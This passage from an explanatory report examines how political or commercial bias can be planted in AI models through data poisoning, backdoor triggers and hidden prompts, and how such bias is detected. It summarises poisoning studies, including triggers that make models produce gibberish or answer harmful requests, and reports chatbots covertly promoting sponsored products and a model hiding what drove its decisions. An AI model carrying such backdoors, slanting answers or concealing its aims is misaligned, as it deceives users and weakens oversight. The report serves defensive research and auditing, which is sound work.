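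Pravda's text could still get into training data, either directly or through sites that developers trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts. A developer that excluded every Pravda site could still train on a Wikipedia sentence that relies on one.

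One small test fits the idea that models learn political vocabulary from the text of each language. According to Centrum.cz, the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi asked several chatbots seven questions about Russia's war against Ukraine. China's DeepSeek answered accurately in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it used the Kremlin's terms in 29% of its answers, presumably two of the seven, and called the invasion a "special military operation". Russian state media use that term every day, so DeepSeek could have learned it from them rather than from Pravda. It may also have picked up the term during a web search rather than in training.

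The memorisation test from the Nature study would test this more directly. Investigators could switch off web search, give a model the first half of sentences that appear only on Pravda sites, and see how often it produces the second half. Since the network copies its articles from other sources, they would first have to find sentences that are its own, perhaps among its translation errors.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

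Until recently, researchers usually assumed that to affect a model through training, someone would need to publish enough pages to make up a fixed percentage of its training data. One earlier experiment planted backdoors by controlling 0.1% of the data. For a model like Olmo 3, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training data, 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of the length used in the experiment described next. The Pravda network published roughly that many in 2024, but an attacker would also need a crawler to collect every document.

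Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that far fewer poison samples can be enough. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received more data, as is usual, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

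Researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise.

The researchers ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

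For the largest model, the 250 documents contained 420,000 of 260 billion tokens:

*420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%*

For the smallest model, the share was about 20 times higher, at 0.0035%, but the attack worked equally well. Its success therefore depended on the number of documents and hardly on their share of the data. This is relevant to a question the Stable Diffusion experiment left open, although a result for text models may not hold for image generators.

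The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued the training of a 6.9-billion-weight model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack's success.

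#### Limits of the result

The experiment started with the documents already in the training data. A web page full of random characters might never get there, since developers filter out low-quality text. An adversary would need to put many more than 250 pages online if most of them were left out.

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that it was practical for outsiders to poison training sets collected from the web. Souly and colleagues, who include Carlini, cite the 2023 paper's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that a training set takes from Wikipedia. Volunteers remove many bad edits quickly, but a copy made before then will still contain them. The estimate doesn't cover what a model would learn from the altered text.

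Even a backdoor that enters during pre-training may not last. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Olmo 3 trained on about 23 times as much text as their largest model, so their finding that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough remains untested at the scale of current commercial models.

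#### From gibberish to opinions

The models learned to break down after a particular trigger, and Souly and colleagues note that more complex behaviour might require more data. Centrum.cz therefore overstates the result when it says that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model.

A political opinion is also harder to plant because other training text can contradict it. Ordinary web pages do not contain the trigger, so the model learns about it only from the 250 documents, and no amount of clean text on other subjects contradicts them. But when a user asks about a well-known politician, the model can draw on millions of pages that describe that person differently.

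Yan and colleagues saw this competition in fine-tuning, where ordinary answers about Joe Biden weakened the effect of the slanted ones. So for an opinion, the proportion of slanted text on the subject probably matters more than the proportion in the whole dataset. Suppose Veldra's marketing manager gets 250 flattering pages into a training set that has only 50 others about the company. The flattering pages would make up 83% of the pages about Veldra. If the manager instead added 250 pages about a presidential candidate who already had five million, they would make up about 0.005% of the pages about that candidate.

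The Llama experiment in the Nature study is closer to planting an opinion. The smallest number of scripted articles tested, 6,400, was enough to slant the model, and the slant survived fine-tuning in English. But Llama had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so there was little to counterbalance the articles, and they were added at the end of its pre-training. Someone who publishes on the web cannot arrange either advantage.

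To bias what a model says about a famous person or a major war, a writer of web pages would have to produce an enormous amount of text, as China's state media do, and that text would still compete with everyone else's. Biasing a model on an obscure subject is much easier, as it was in fine-tuning. Fewer people will ask a chatbot about an obscure subject, but those who do may have nowhere else to check the answer.

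## Whether biased models change people's views

An adversary who achieves a high bias rate will influence society only if people read the biased answers and then think, vote or buy differently. The experiments described so far measured what models produce but not what people believe after seeing it.

Other researchers have tested the effect on people, usually by giving a model hidden instructions to favour one side and assigning participants to it at random. Some experiments tested open persuasion, in which a chatbot visibly argues for a position. Others tested slanted help, in which the user wants something else, such as a draft letter or a book to read, and the model's choice of words, facts or options favours one side. A user who is thinking about the letter may not notice the slant, and so may not resist it. A bias trained into a general-purpose chatbot would mostly reach people through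 slanted help.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. For 508 of these people, hidden prompts made the model argue that social media is good for society, and for the other 491, that it is bad.

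People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side it favored. Convenience explains part of this, since those who finished in under 160 seconds were the most affected. But the assistant also influenced people who took four to six minutes, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

The researchers then asked participants for their own opinion in a survey. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it. The researchers also expressed the difference as an effect size:

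*d = difference between two groups' average answers ÷ standard deviation of the answers*

The effect size was 0.22 for the assistant that praised social media and 0.19 for the one that criticised it. Researchers usually call effects of this size small. If the answers followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 would move an average person to about the 59th percentile of the control group. The two assistants moved people in opposite directions, so the slant must have mattered, not just the presence of an assistant.

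Jakesch and colleagues tested only one topic, which they chose because few people hold entrenched views on it. They did not measure how long the shift lasted but thought it was probably temporary.

Most participants did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The slant appeared in participants' writing from the first sentence, which makes it less likely that the assistant gradually persuaded them with arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another possible mechanism, in which people who write with AI spend less time searching their memory for ideas and more time judging and developing the ideas on the screen.

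Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work to more contested issues in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the experiments had over 2,500 participants, whose views moved towards the AI's position whatever their political leanings. The suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people pre-written arguments, so writing with the assistant had an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves.

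The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports that people's opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. This figure is second-hand and calls for some caution. Particle.news adds that opinions shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text. If so, Digital Watch's explanation, that people change their minds because they write the biased views themselves, cannot account for the whole effect.

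### Political questions and a city budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of slanted answers on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each person used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the slant created by hidden instructions. Participants knew they would use AI models, but not that some were biased.

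In one task, participants rated an obscure political topic, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), asked the chatbot about it and rated it again. Most used the chatbot like a search engine, and only about 6% wanted its opinion. The researchers compared each biased model with the neutral one for each party, separately on topics that conservatives usually support and topics that liberals usually support. Five of these eight comparisons showed a statistically significant shift towards the model's bias. On the liberal topics, for example, the conservative model roughly quadrupled the odds that a Democrat would move further in the conservative direction.

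The liberal model had no more effect on those topics than the neutral one, which had unexpectedly moved members of both parties to the left. A model without a planted bias can therefore also change people's views, and the experiment measures only the additional effect of the planted bias.

In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, when the model opposed the participant's party.

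| Service | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes were in the direction of the model's bias, but only four differed significantly from the changes made by people who used the neutral model. These were education and veterans for Democrats, and education and public safety for Republicans.

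Nearly half the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, so this task was closer to open advice. The slanted models emphasised different considerations from the neutral one, such as the safety of citizens or the needs of vulnerable residents, but did not use noticeably different persuasion techniques. A budget suggestion can be slanted in this way without any false statements, so the bias is hard to find by checking facts.

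Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and the money was imaginary. A real mayor would also hear from officials, residents and the council.

### Choosing a product

The most relevant evidence for a company like Veldra, the invented bicycle maker, comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a traditional search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, and participants did not know that the search engine or chatbot would promote those books.

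Participants chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with the chatbots that tried to persuade them and 22.4% of the time with the search engine, barely more than the 20% that random choice would produce. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so the books' quality can't explain the difference. When the researchers told the model to conceal its aim, fewer than 10% of participants detected the promotion.

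This effect is much larger than the one in the writing experiments, but the measures are hard to compare. Someone with no particular book in mind loses little by accepting a suggestion, while a person buying a bicycle would probably compare prices and visit a shop. But a seller benefits once the customer pays, even if the customer's opinion doesn't change for long.

### Biased pictures and repeated judgements

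Pictures from Stable Diffusion can also change people's views. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) found that seeing inclusive sets of generated faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases, while seeing non-inclusive sets increased them. Labelling the pictures as AI-generated made no significant difference.

The result supports the concern about planted stereotypes, such as a model showing every doctor as a man, but is weaker evidence about other planted features, such as a president's red tie.

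*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examines what happens when people repeatedly see biased AI output. Participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and decided whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but an AI system trained on other people's slightly biased answers chose "more sad" about 65% of the time.

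A new group then did the task 300 times. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Before they saw any of the AI's answers, they called 49.9% of the sets more sad. During the experiment, this share of their initial answers rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They had learned the AI's bias and applied it to new faces before seeing its answer. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

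In Glickman and Sharot's study, the bias came from training data instead of a prompt, and its effect grew with repetition. But a quick judgement about faces is very different from a view on abortion or taxes, which people may have held for years. Glickman and Sharot also report that people learned social biases from a widely used image generator, which makes the result more relevant to the concern about Stable Diffusion.

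### Evidence from open persuasion

The largest of the new experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested open persuasion in nearly 19,000 conversations between 6,923 participants and either a leading AI model or a human persuader. In the first three of the four studies, the persuader argued for a British policy, while a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

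These conversations differ too much from slanted help to show how much an unannounced bias would change people's views, but they suggest how long such a change might last. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale. If a conversation devoted to persuasion has so little lasting effect, a single slanted answer or email draft probably has less.

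The AI's advantage over people also depended on how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to about 50 words, sent at human speed, it was no more persuasive than trained debaters. A writing assistant that suggests a sentence or two could not rely on quantity in the same way.

However, participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A biased model could therefore mislead people with falsehoods as well as with selected facts.

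Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a supplier can influence public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Campaigners on one side might get less help from a model even if both sides have the same access to it. The Oversight Board recorded refusals to write protest flyers, which could have this effect if they fell mainly on one side, even if nothing the model wrote was biased.

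### Warnings, knowledge of AI and political views

Warnings did not protect people who wrote with a biased assistant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave the warnings before and after the task, and Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped". In the e-book experiment, a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence either.

In the political experiment, recognising the bias did not seem to protect participants from its influence. About 54% of participants given a slanted model judged it to be biased, and their views shifted about as much as those of participants who did not. This is fairly weak evidence, because the groups were small and the researchers asked about bias only after the conversations, when the model could already have influenced the answer.

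Warnings have worked better in other studies. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 people discussed a mistaken belief about economics with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Telling participants that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning gave participants some protection when they read it before a chatbot tried to change their views.

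*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) studied a task unrelated to politics, in which participants classified items with help from a biased AI. Warnings made participants less likely to adopt the AI's errors in all three experiments. In one experiment, however, warned participants still followed the AI's wrong suggestions while using it, and the benefit appeared only when they later worked alone.

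These results may be mixed because a warning helps people who are already judging claims, as they do in an argument or a classification task, but not people who are focused on wording a paragraph. No experiment has compared the same warning across these settings, so this is a guess. A covert bias also limits which warnings are possible, since a provider can tell users which way a model leans only if the provider knows and is willing to say so.

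Knowledge of AI offered slight protection against the model's bias in the political experiment. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted less on the conservative topics, but most of the other results were too weak to be conclusive. People rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly may have differed in other ways, such as education or confidence.

Holding opposing political views did little to stop people from being persuaded. In the budget experiment, members of both parties moved away from their usual priorities, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. In the writing experiment, however, people accepted fewer suggestions from an assistant that contradicted them. Few of these experiments tested the beliefs people defend most strongly, such as loyalty to a presidential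 candidate.

### From an experiment to a whole population

Most of these experiments used hidden prompts to create the bias. Readers see only the text, so an equally slanted answer should affect them the same way whether the slant came from a prompt or from training. Producing an equally slanted answer through training is difficult. Jakesch and colleagues tried fine-tuning but abandoned it because the models did not consistently express the intended opinion. When they used prompts, 86% of the full sentences their assistant suggested supported the chosen side. The poisoned Alpaca model criticised Joe Biden in less than half of its answers about him, so its users would see a weaker and less consistent slant, and only if they asked about him.

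The participants were also paid for their attention, usually for a few minutes. Outside an experiment, people read news from several sources, talk to friends and may use other chatbots with different leanings. Hackenburg and colleagues note that few people would discuss a policy with an AI for 14 minutes, the median conversation length in their study, unless they were paid.

The argument for concern rests on scale and repeated use. Jakesch and colleagues observe that their participants used the assistant once, whereas many people use such tools regularly. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) puts the number of people who draft or refine text with AI in the hundreds of millions, and millions may use the same model. Different writers' biases partly cancel out, but a biased model pushes all its users in the same direction. Other people also read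 what those users write with it, and some of that text may later enter the training data of new models.

A rough calculation shows what this could amount to:

*average shift in the population = share of people affected × average shift among them*

If one adult in ten discussed a policy with a biased model, and each was affected as strongly as the participants in the British study, the average opinion would move by 0.1 × 12.9 = 1.29 points on the 100-point scale at first, and by 0.19 points some months later. Slanted help would probably affect each person less, but it could reach people who would never agree to debate a chatbot.

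Repetition would largely determine whether the lasting effect was closer to 1.29 or 0.19. If each new conversation renewed the shift, it might never fade. It might also grow, as it did in the experiment with faces, or people might recognise the slant and discount it. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repetition as a question for future research. Evidence from television suggests that continued exposure can matter. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. But the comparison is loose, because people choose a news channel for its politics more often than they choose a writing assistant for that reason.

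Some adversaries don't need a lasting effect or a large audience. A shift that fades within months could still decide a close election if the bias appeared in the final week. If the person asking about the budget really were the mayor, a shift of a few percentage points would move public money after a single conversation.

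## How an injected bias can be found or prevented

People who want to find or prevent an injected bias can inspect the training data, control who changes the model, test its answers or examine its weights. These methods require different access and work against different adversaries.

| Check | Access needed | Whom it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting training data and its origin | The data and records of where they came from | Web writers, vendors, annotators, insiders who add examples |
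| Controlling and logging changes | Authority over the company's systems | Insiders who edit data, weights or prompts |
| Testing answers | Permission to send requests | Any adversary, if testers ask the right questions |
| Examining internals | The weights | Anyone who altered the model, if the method recognises the change |

Customers of a closed model can only test its answers. If the company itself injects the bias, it controls the other three checks, and outsiders can use them only if it publishes the material or gives auditors access.

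### Training data and its origin

A filter has to be extremely accurate to keep out a small number of planted documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. If a filter removes 99.9% of such documents, an adversary needs a crawler to collect 250,000 so that 250 get through. The Pravda network published more than that in an average month of 2024, by NewsGuard's count. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a training set of 100 trillion tokens, in which the planted text would make up about 0.0003% before filtering. Filters also discard harmless text, which can make the model less capable.

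The search is easier for an investigator who already suspects a particular bias. Someone who thinks a chatbot favours Veldra can search the training data for that name and read the results. Checks of the training data also exposed the planted examples in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. A search for names would still miss stories or code that carry a bias without mentioning its subject.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the address and collection date of every web page, the model that wrote each piece of synthetic text, and every filter or edit applied later. Developers can use these records to find patterns in where texts came from, though not to tell whether a text is slanted. For example, if one contractor wrote all 300 dialogues that praise Veldra, a count by contractor would show it.

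An insider might weaken the filter instead of writing samples that pass it. To detect this, developers can regularly feed the filter samples that it should reject. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

### Changes to data, weights and prompts

A company can protect a finished model with a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. When the company approves a version, an authorised employee signs its hash with a digital key, and the company checks at intervals that the model it serves has the same hash. This can reveal that someone has swapped the approved model for an altered one, but it cannot reveal a bias that entered the model before approval.

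The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the data, settings and weights at every step, but they expect this to require too much storage. Developers already save versions at intervals and measure their performance. This exposes crude damage to the weights, but a well-made bias may leave performance unchanged.

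Banerjee and Aarne also want more than one person to approve any change to a dataset or filter and any model release. An engineer who wanted to add slanted examples would then have to persuade or deceive a colleague. But the computer system has to enforce the rule, or someone may bypass it, as happened with xAI's review of prompt changes. An executive who can override the system or choose the approvers could also get around the rule.

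There is little public evidence that companies use all these controls. Banerjee and Aarne recommend them but say that companies do not adopt many of them because they slow down work too much.

A bias in a prompt is easier to confirm when the prompt is published. xAI put Grok 4's prompt on GitHub, and Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, used it to test a method of detecting bias. They note that xAI never published the altered Grok 3 prompt behind the "white genocide" replies. Anthropic says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it also publishes the prompt for its Claude chatbot, although API customers can configure the model differently. A published prompt helps outsiders only if it is the one in use, and they can't learn anything about the weights from it.

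Many outside audits only test a model's answers, which Banerjee and Aarne consider insufficient for national security. They propose that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison a leading model. Unlike the Stable Diffusion experiment, such an exercise could test whether filters and colleagues stop the poisoned data before training.

### Paired tests for political bias

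In paired testing, testers make the same request for opposite sides of an issue, such as persuasive essays for and against gun control, and compare the answers. They need both essays because one in favour of gun control is poor evidence of bias if the user asked for it.

Anthropic's version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks such as essays, stories and jokes. A grading model checks whether both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. If a model writes three full paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's, the pair gets a low score for even-handedness. The test separately counts refusals and answers that acknowledge opposing views.

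In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. The small differences among the top scores mean little. Anthropic gave its own models a system prompt asking for even-handedness, but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two models agreed on 92% of pairs of answers and differed most on Llama 4's answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic reports that its later model Sonnet 5 performs similarly to its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity.

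OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores each answer separately. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
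- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Emotionally worded liberal questions produced more bias than equally emotional conservative ones. OpenAI published these results three months after the executive order against "woke AI". Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted it was still unclear how companies could comply with the order.

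OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers to real users show political bias, but that total includes answers about topics such as recipes and computer code. Suppose one answer in 100 concerned politics. Then up to 1% of the political answers could be biased. A grader that reads one answer at a time may also miss a slant that shows only when the answer is compared with the one for the other side.

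### Covert bias and consistency training

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of slant. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered criticism of particular laws and movements. Either answer might seem reasonable on its own.

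One test uses 50 pairs of people or ideas, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and has the model argue for and against each. A judge compares how the two answers use 38 techniques, including selective facts, loaded words and stricter standards of proof for one side. The result is a score for "sentiment consistency". A separate score, "helpfulness consistency", measures how directly the model did what the user asked.

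Both scores are necessary because a model could achieve balance by giving everyone vague answers. The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading, because the judge rates each answer separately and the researchers average the ratings. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other therefore scores the same as one that half-helps both. Anthropic's test, which Phan and colleagues also ran, measures this difference better.

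The table gives some of their results. A dash means that they reported no score.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
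| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

A model can do well on Anthropic's test and still use different language about each side, as GPT-5.5 and Gemini did. Grok 4.3 scored 53%, far below the 96% that Anthropic reported for Grok 4. The newer model may be less even-handed, but differences in the system prompt, settings or judge could also have contributed to the gap.

The last row shows the effect of the researchers' remedy. For each training topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer as reference points. It then graded Qwen's answers, and the highest reward went to those midway between the two. To discourage empty answers, the researchers multiplied this reward by another for usefulness:

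*reward = reward for balance × reward for usefulness*

The researchers mixed in other prompts that rewarded only direct help, and used roughly 500 prompts of each kind. Qwen's improvement on their own test is unsurprising, since they had trained it against the same list of techniques. Its rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test is stronger evidence because that test's prompts differ substantially from theirs.

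A developer could use this training to reduce an accidental or injected slant. But whoever supplies the two reference answers decides what counts as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that lopsided reference answers teach the model a lopsided idea of balance. A developer could therefore bias the model by deliberately supplying lopsided answers.

### Whether broad political bias is easy to detect

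Banerjee and Aarne call broad ideological bias "relatively straightforward to detect". It has no trigger, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive political topics. They think the US government's main obstacle to doing this is a lack of staff and resources. Phan and colleagues stress that users often cannot see covert bias in a single answer and that it becomes detectable only across many answers.

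A slant can be easy for an evaluator to detect and still influence users who never hear about the evaluation, because an evaluator can compare thousands of answers while a user may read only one. The published tests from Anthropic, OpenAI, and Phan and colleagues also concentrate on American politics, so a model could do well on them and still repeat the Chinese government's views on Taiwan.

It is harder to decide whether a difference between two answers is a bias. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but someone has to decide which questions lack that consensus. Phan and colleagues cite research in which training models to be truthful also moved them to the political left. Moving such a model back to the midpoint could make it less accurate, but it could also correct a slant in the material used to train it to be truthful.

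The political economist Andrew Hall suggests that companies could also measure how users perceive their models' political slant and adjust the models in response. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that he and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some popular models as left-leaning. Adjusting models this way might increase trust, but user perceptions would be a poor way to find a covert bias, since most people who wrote with a slanted assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment did not notice the slant.

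Banerjee and Aarne accept that government assessments of neutrality can easily become political. People could also dispute what counts as neutral in commercial recommendations. A neutral chatbot might recommend the bicycle maker Veldra according to its market share, according to its reviews, or as often as every other maker. People can agree more easily that a model's answers have changed than they can agree on what those answers should have been.

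### Comparing answers over time

Kröger and Barkett's method tests only whether a chatbot's answers change over time. The tester asks the chatbot a few general questions about politics or religion, several times each, and repeats the process later. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each date, and measures how similar the two averages are.

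To allow for normal variation in wording, the software repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers to each question into two random groups. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce groups as different as the real ones, the software reports a change.

The researchers simulated bias by editing the system prompts of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Some edits gave the model a religious outlook, and others gave it a belief in a conspiracy theory with an instruction not to mention that belief. The test detected 185 of 186 conspiracy-theory edits, even though its questions did not ask about the theory. Across all experiments, it detected 444 of 454 changes and raised five false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt had not changed.

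The method does not need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on a closed product. However, it cannot distinguish a political change from a harmless one. A spelling mistake in a system prompt can set it off, and a routine model update could too, so a person still has to read the answers. Repeated use also increases false alarms. At the 5% threshold, a tester who checks an unchanged model every month for a year has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

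Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to prompts. A bias trained into the weights might also shift the answers to general questions, but not if it appears only after a rare trigger. The test also needs answers from before the change, so it cannot find a bias the model already had at release.

### Why triggers are hard to find

If a share *p* of test prompts contains the trigger, the chance that *n* random prompts include it at least once is:

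*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including it, and a test with about 3,000 has a 95% chance. Many triggers are rarer. The words "president" and "writing" hardly ever occurred together in the Midjourney collection, so testers would need about 3.5 million similar prompts for a 63% chance of including one with both words.

One answer that recommends Veldra does not show that the bias rate has changed. Suppose testers send the Veldra chatbot 1,000 questions about bicycles, one of which mentions cycling in the rain, and an untouched model would recommend Veldra in 4% of its answers, or about 40 times. The backdoor raises the chance of a recommendation on the rain question from 4% to 62%. This raises the expected total only from 40 to 40.6, but chance alone often changes the total by six or more.

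If the testers guess the topic and ask only about cycling in the rain, they see the whole rise, so a good guess helps more than many random questions.

Software can suggest which biases to test for. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues had one model read 30 sample applications for a job, loan or university place and list details that might influence a decision. Other models created pairs of applications that differed in one such detail, and the researchers compared the decisions across hundreds or thousands of pairs.

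In tests of possible biases suggested by a language model, QwQ-32B invited job applicants to interview 4 percentage points more often if they spoke better Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, and mentioned religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Reading a model's written reasoning is therefore not a reliable way to find a bias. The search can also miss any bias the suggesting model doesn't think of, and a trigger made of two ordinary words gives that model far more possibilities to consider. Finding a bias this way doesn't show whether anyone planted it.

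### When biased answers are rare

Testers who collect thousands of answers usually need a model to judge them. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured how often such judges make mistakes. They instructed two small models to produce ten kinds of manipulation, including political and commercial manipulation, in half of a large set of answers. They then used other models to look for the manipulation.

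With a description of the manipulation, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of manipulated answers and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. Without the description, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% without a description. Claude Opus 4 missed 2% but flagged 66% of clean answers. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer clean answers than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulated ones.

These errors matter more when manipulation is rare. The share of flagged answers that are really manipulated, called precision, is:

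*precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)*

If 100 of 10,000 answers were manipulated, GPT-4.1, at its better error rates, would find 88 of them and wrongly flag 990 clean answers, so only 8% of the answers it flagged would be manipulated. If half the answers were manipulated, about 90% of those it flagged would be. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, like the one in the EU's AI Act, are hard to enforce with current methods. They consider their test easier than real audits because the manipulation was overt and each case involved a single answer.

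An imperfect judge can still help testers who have an untouched version of the model. Suppose 5% of the suspect model's answers are biased and none of the untouched version's are. With the same error rates, the judge would flag 13.9% of the suspect model's answers and 10% of the untouched version's. With 1,000 answers from each, that gap would be unlikely to arise by chance, although the testers still couldn't be sure which individual answers were biased.

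### Looking inside the model

People who have the weights can also study the patterns of numbers inside the model as it processes a request. Banerjee and Aarne say that such methods can often detect backdoors that tests of the model's answers miss. Fully examining a leading model is expensive because the model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. It also might not find a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some simple models can contain undetectable ones.

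Banerjee and Aarne recommend examining the internals and testing the answers of every version of the model saved during training, as well as the final one. If a preference for Veldra appeared in one version but not in the one before it, investigators could focus on the data used and changes made between the two.

Access to both a model and its training data may also help investigators explain a bias they have found. Srivastav and colleagues cite an auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective, as a demonstration of methods that trace behaviour to training data. For most commercial models, only the developer has both the weights and the data.

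## The adversaries compared

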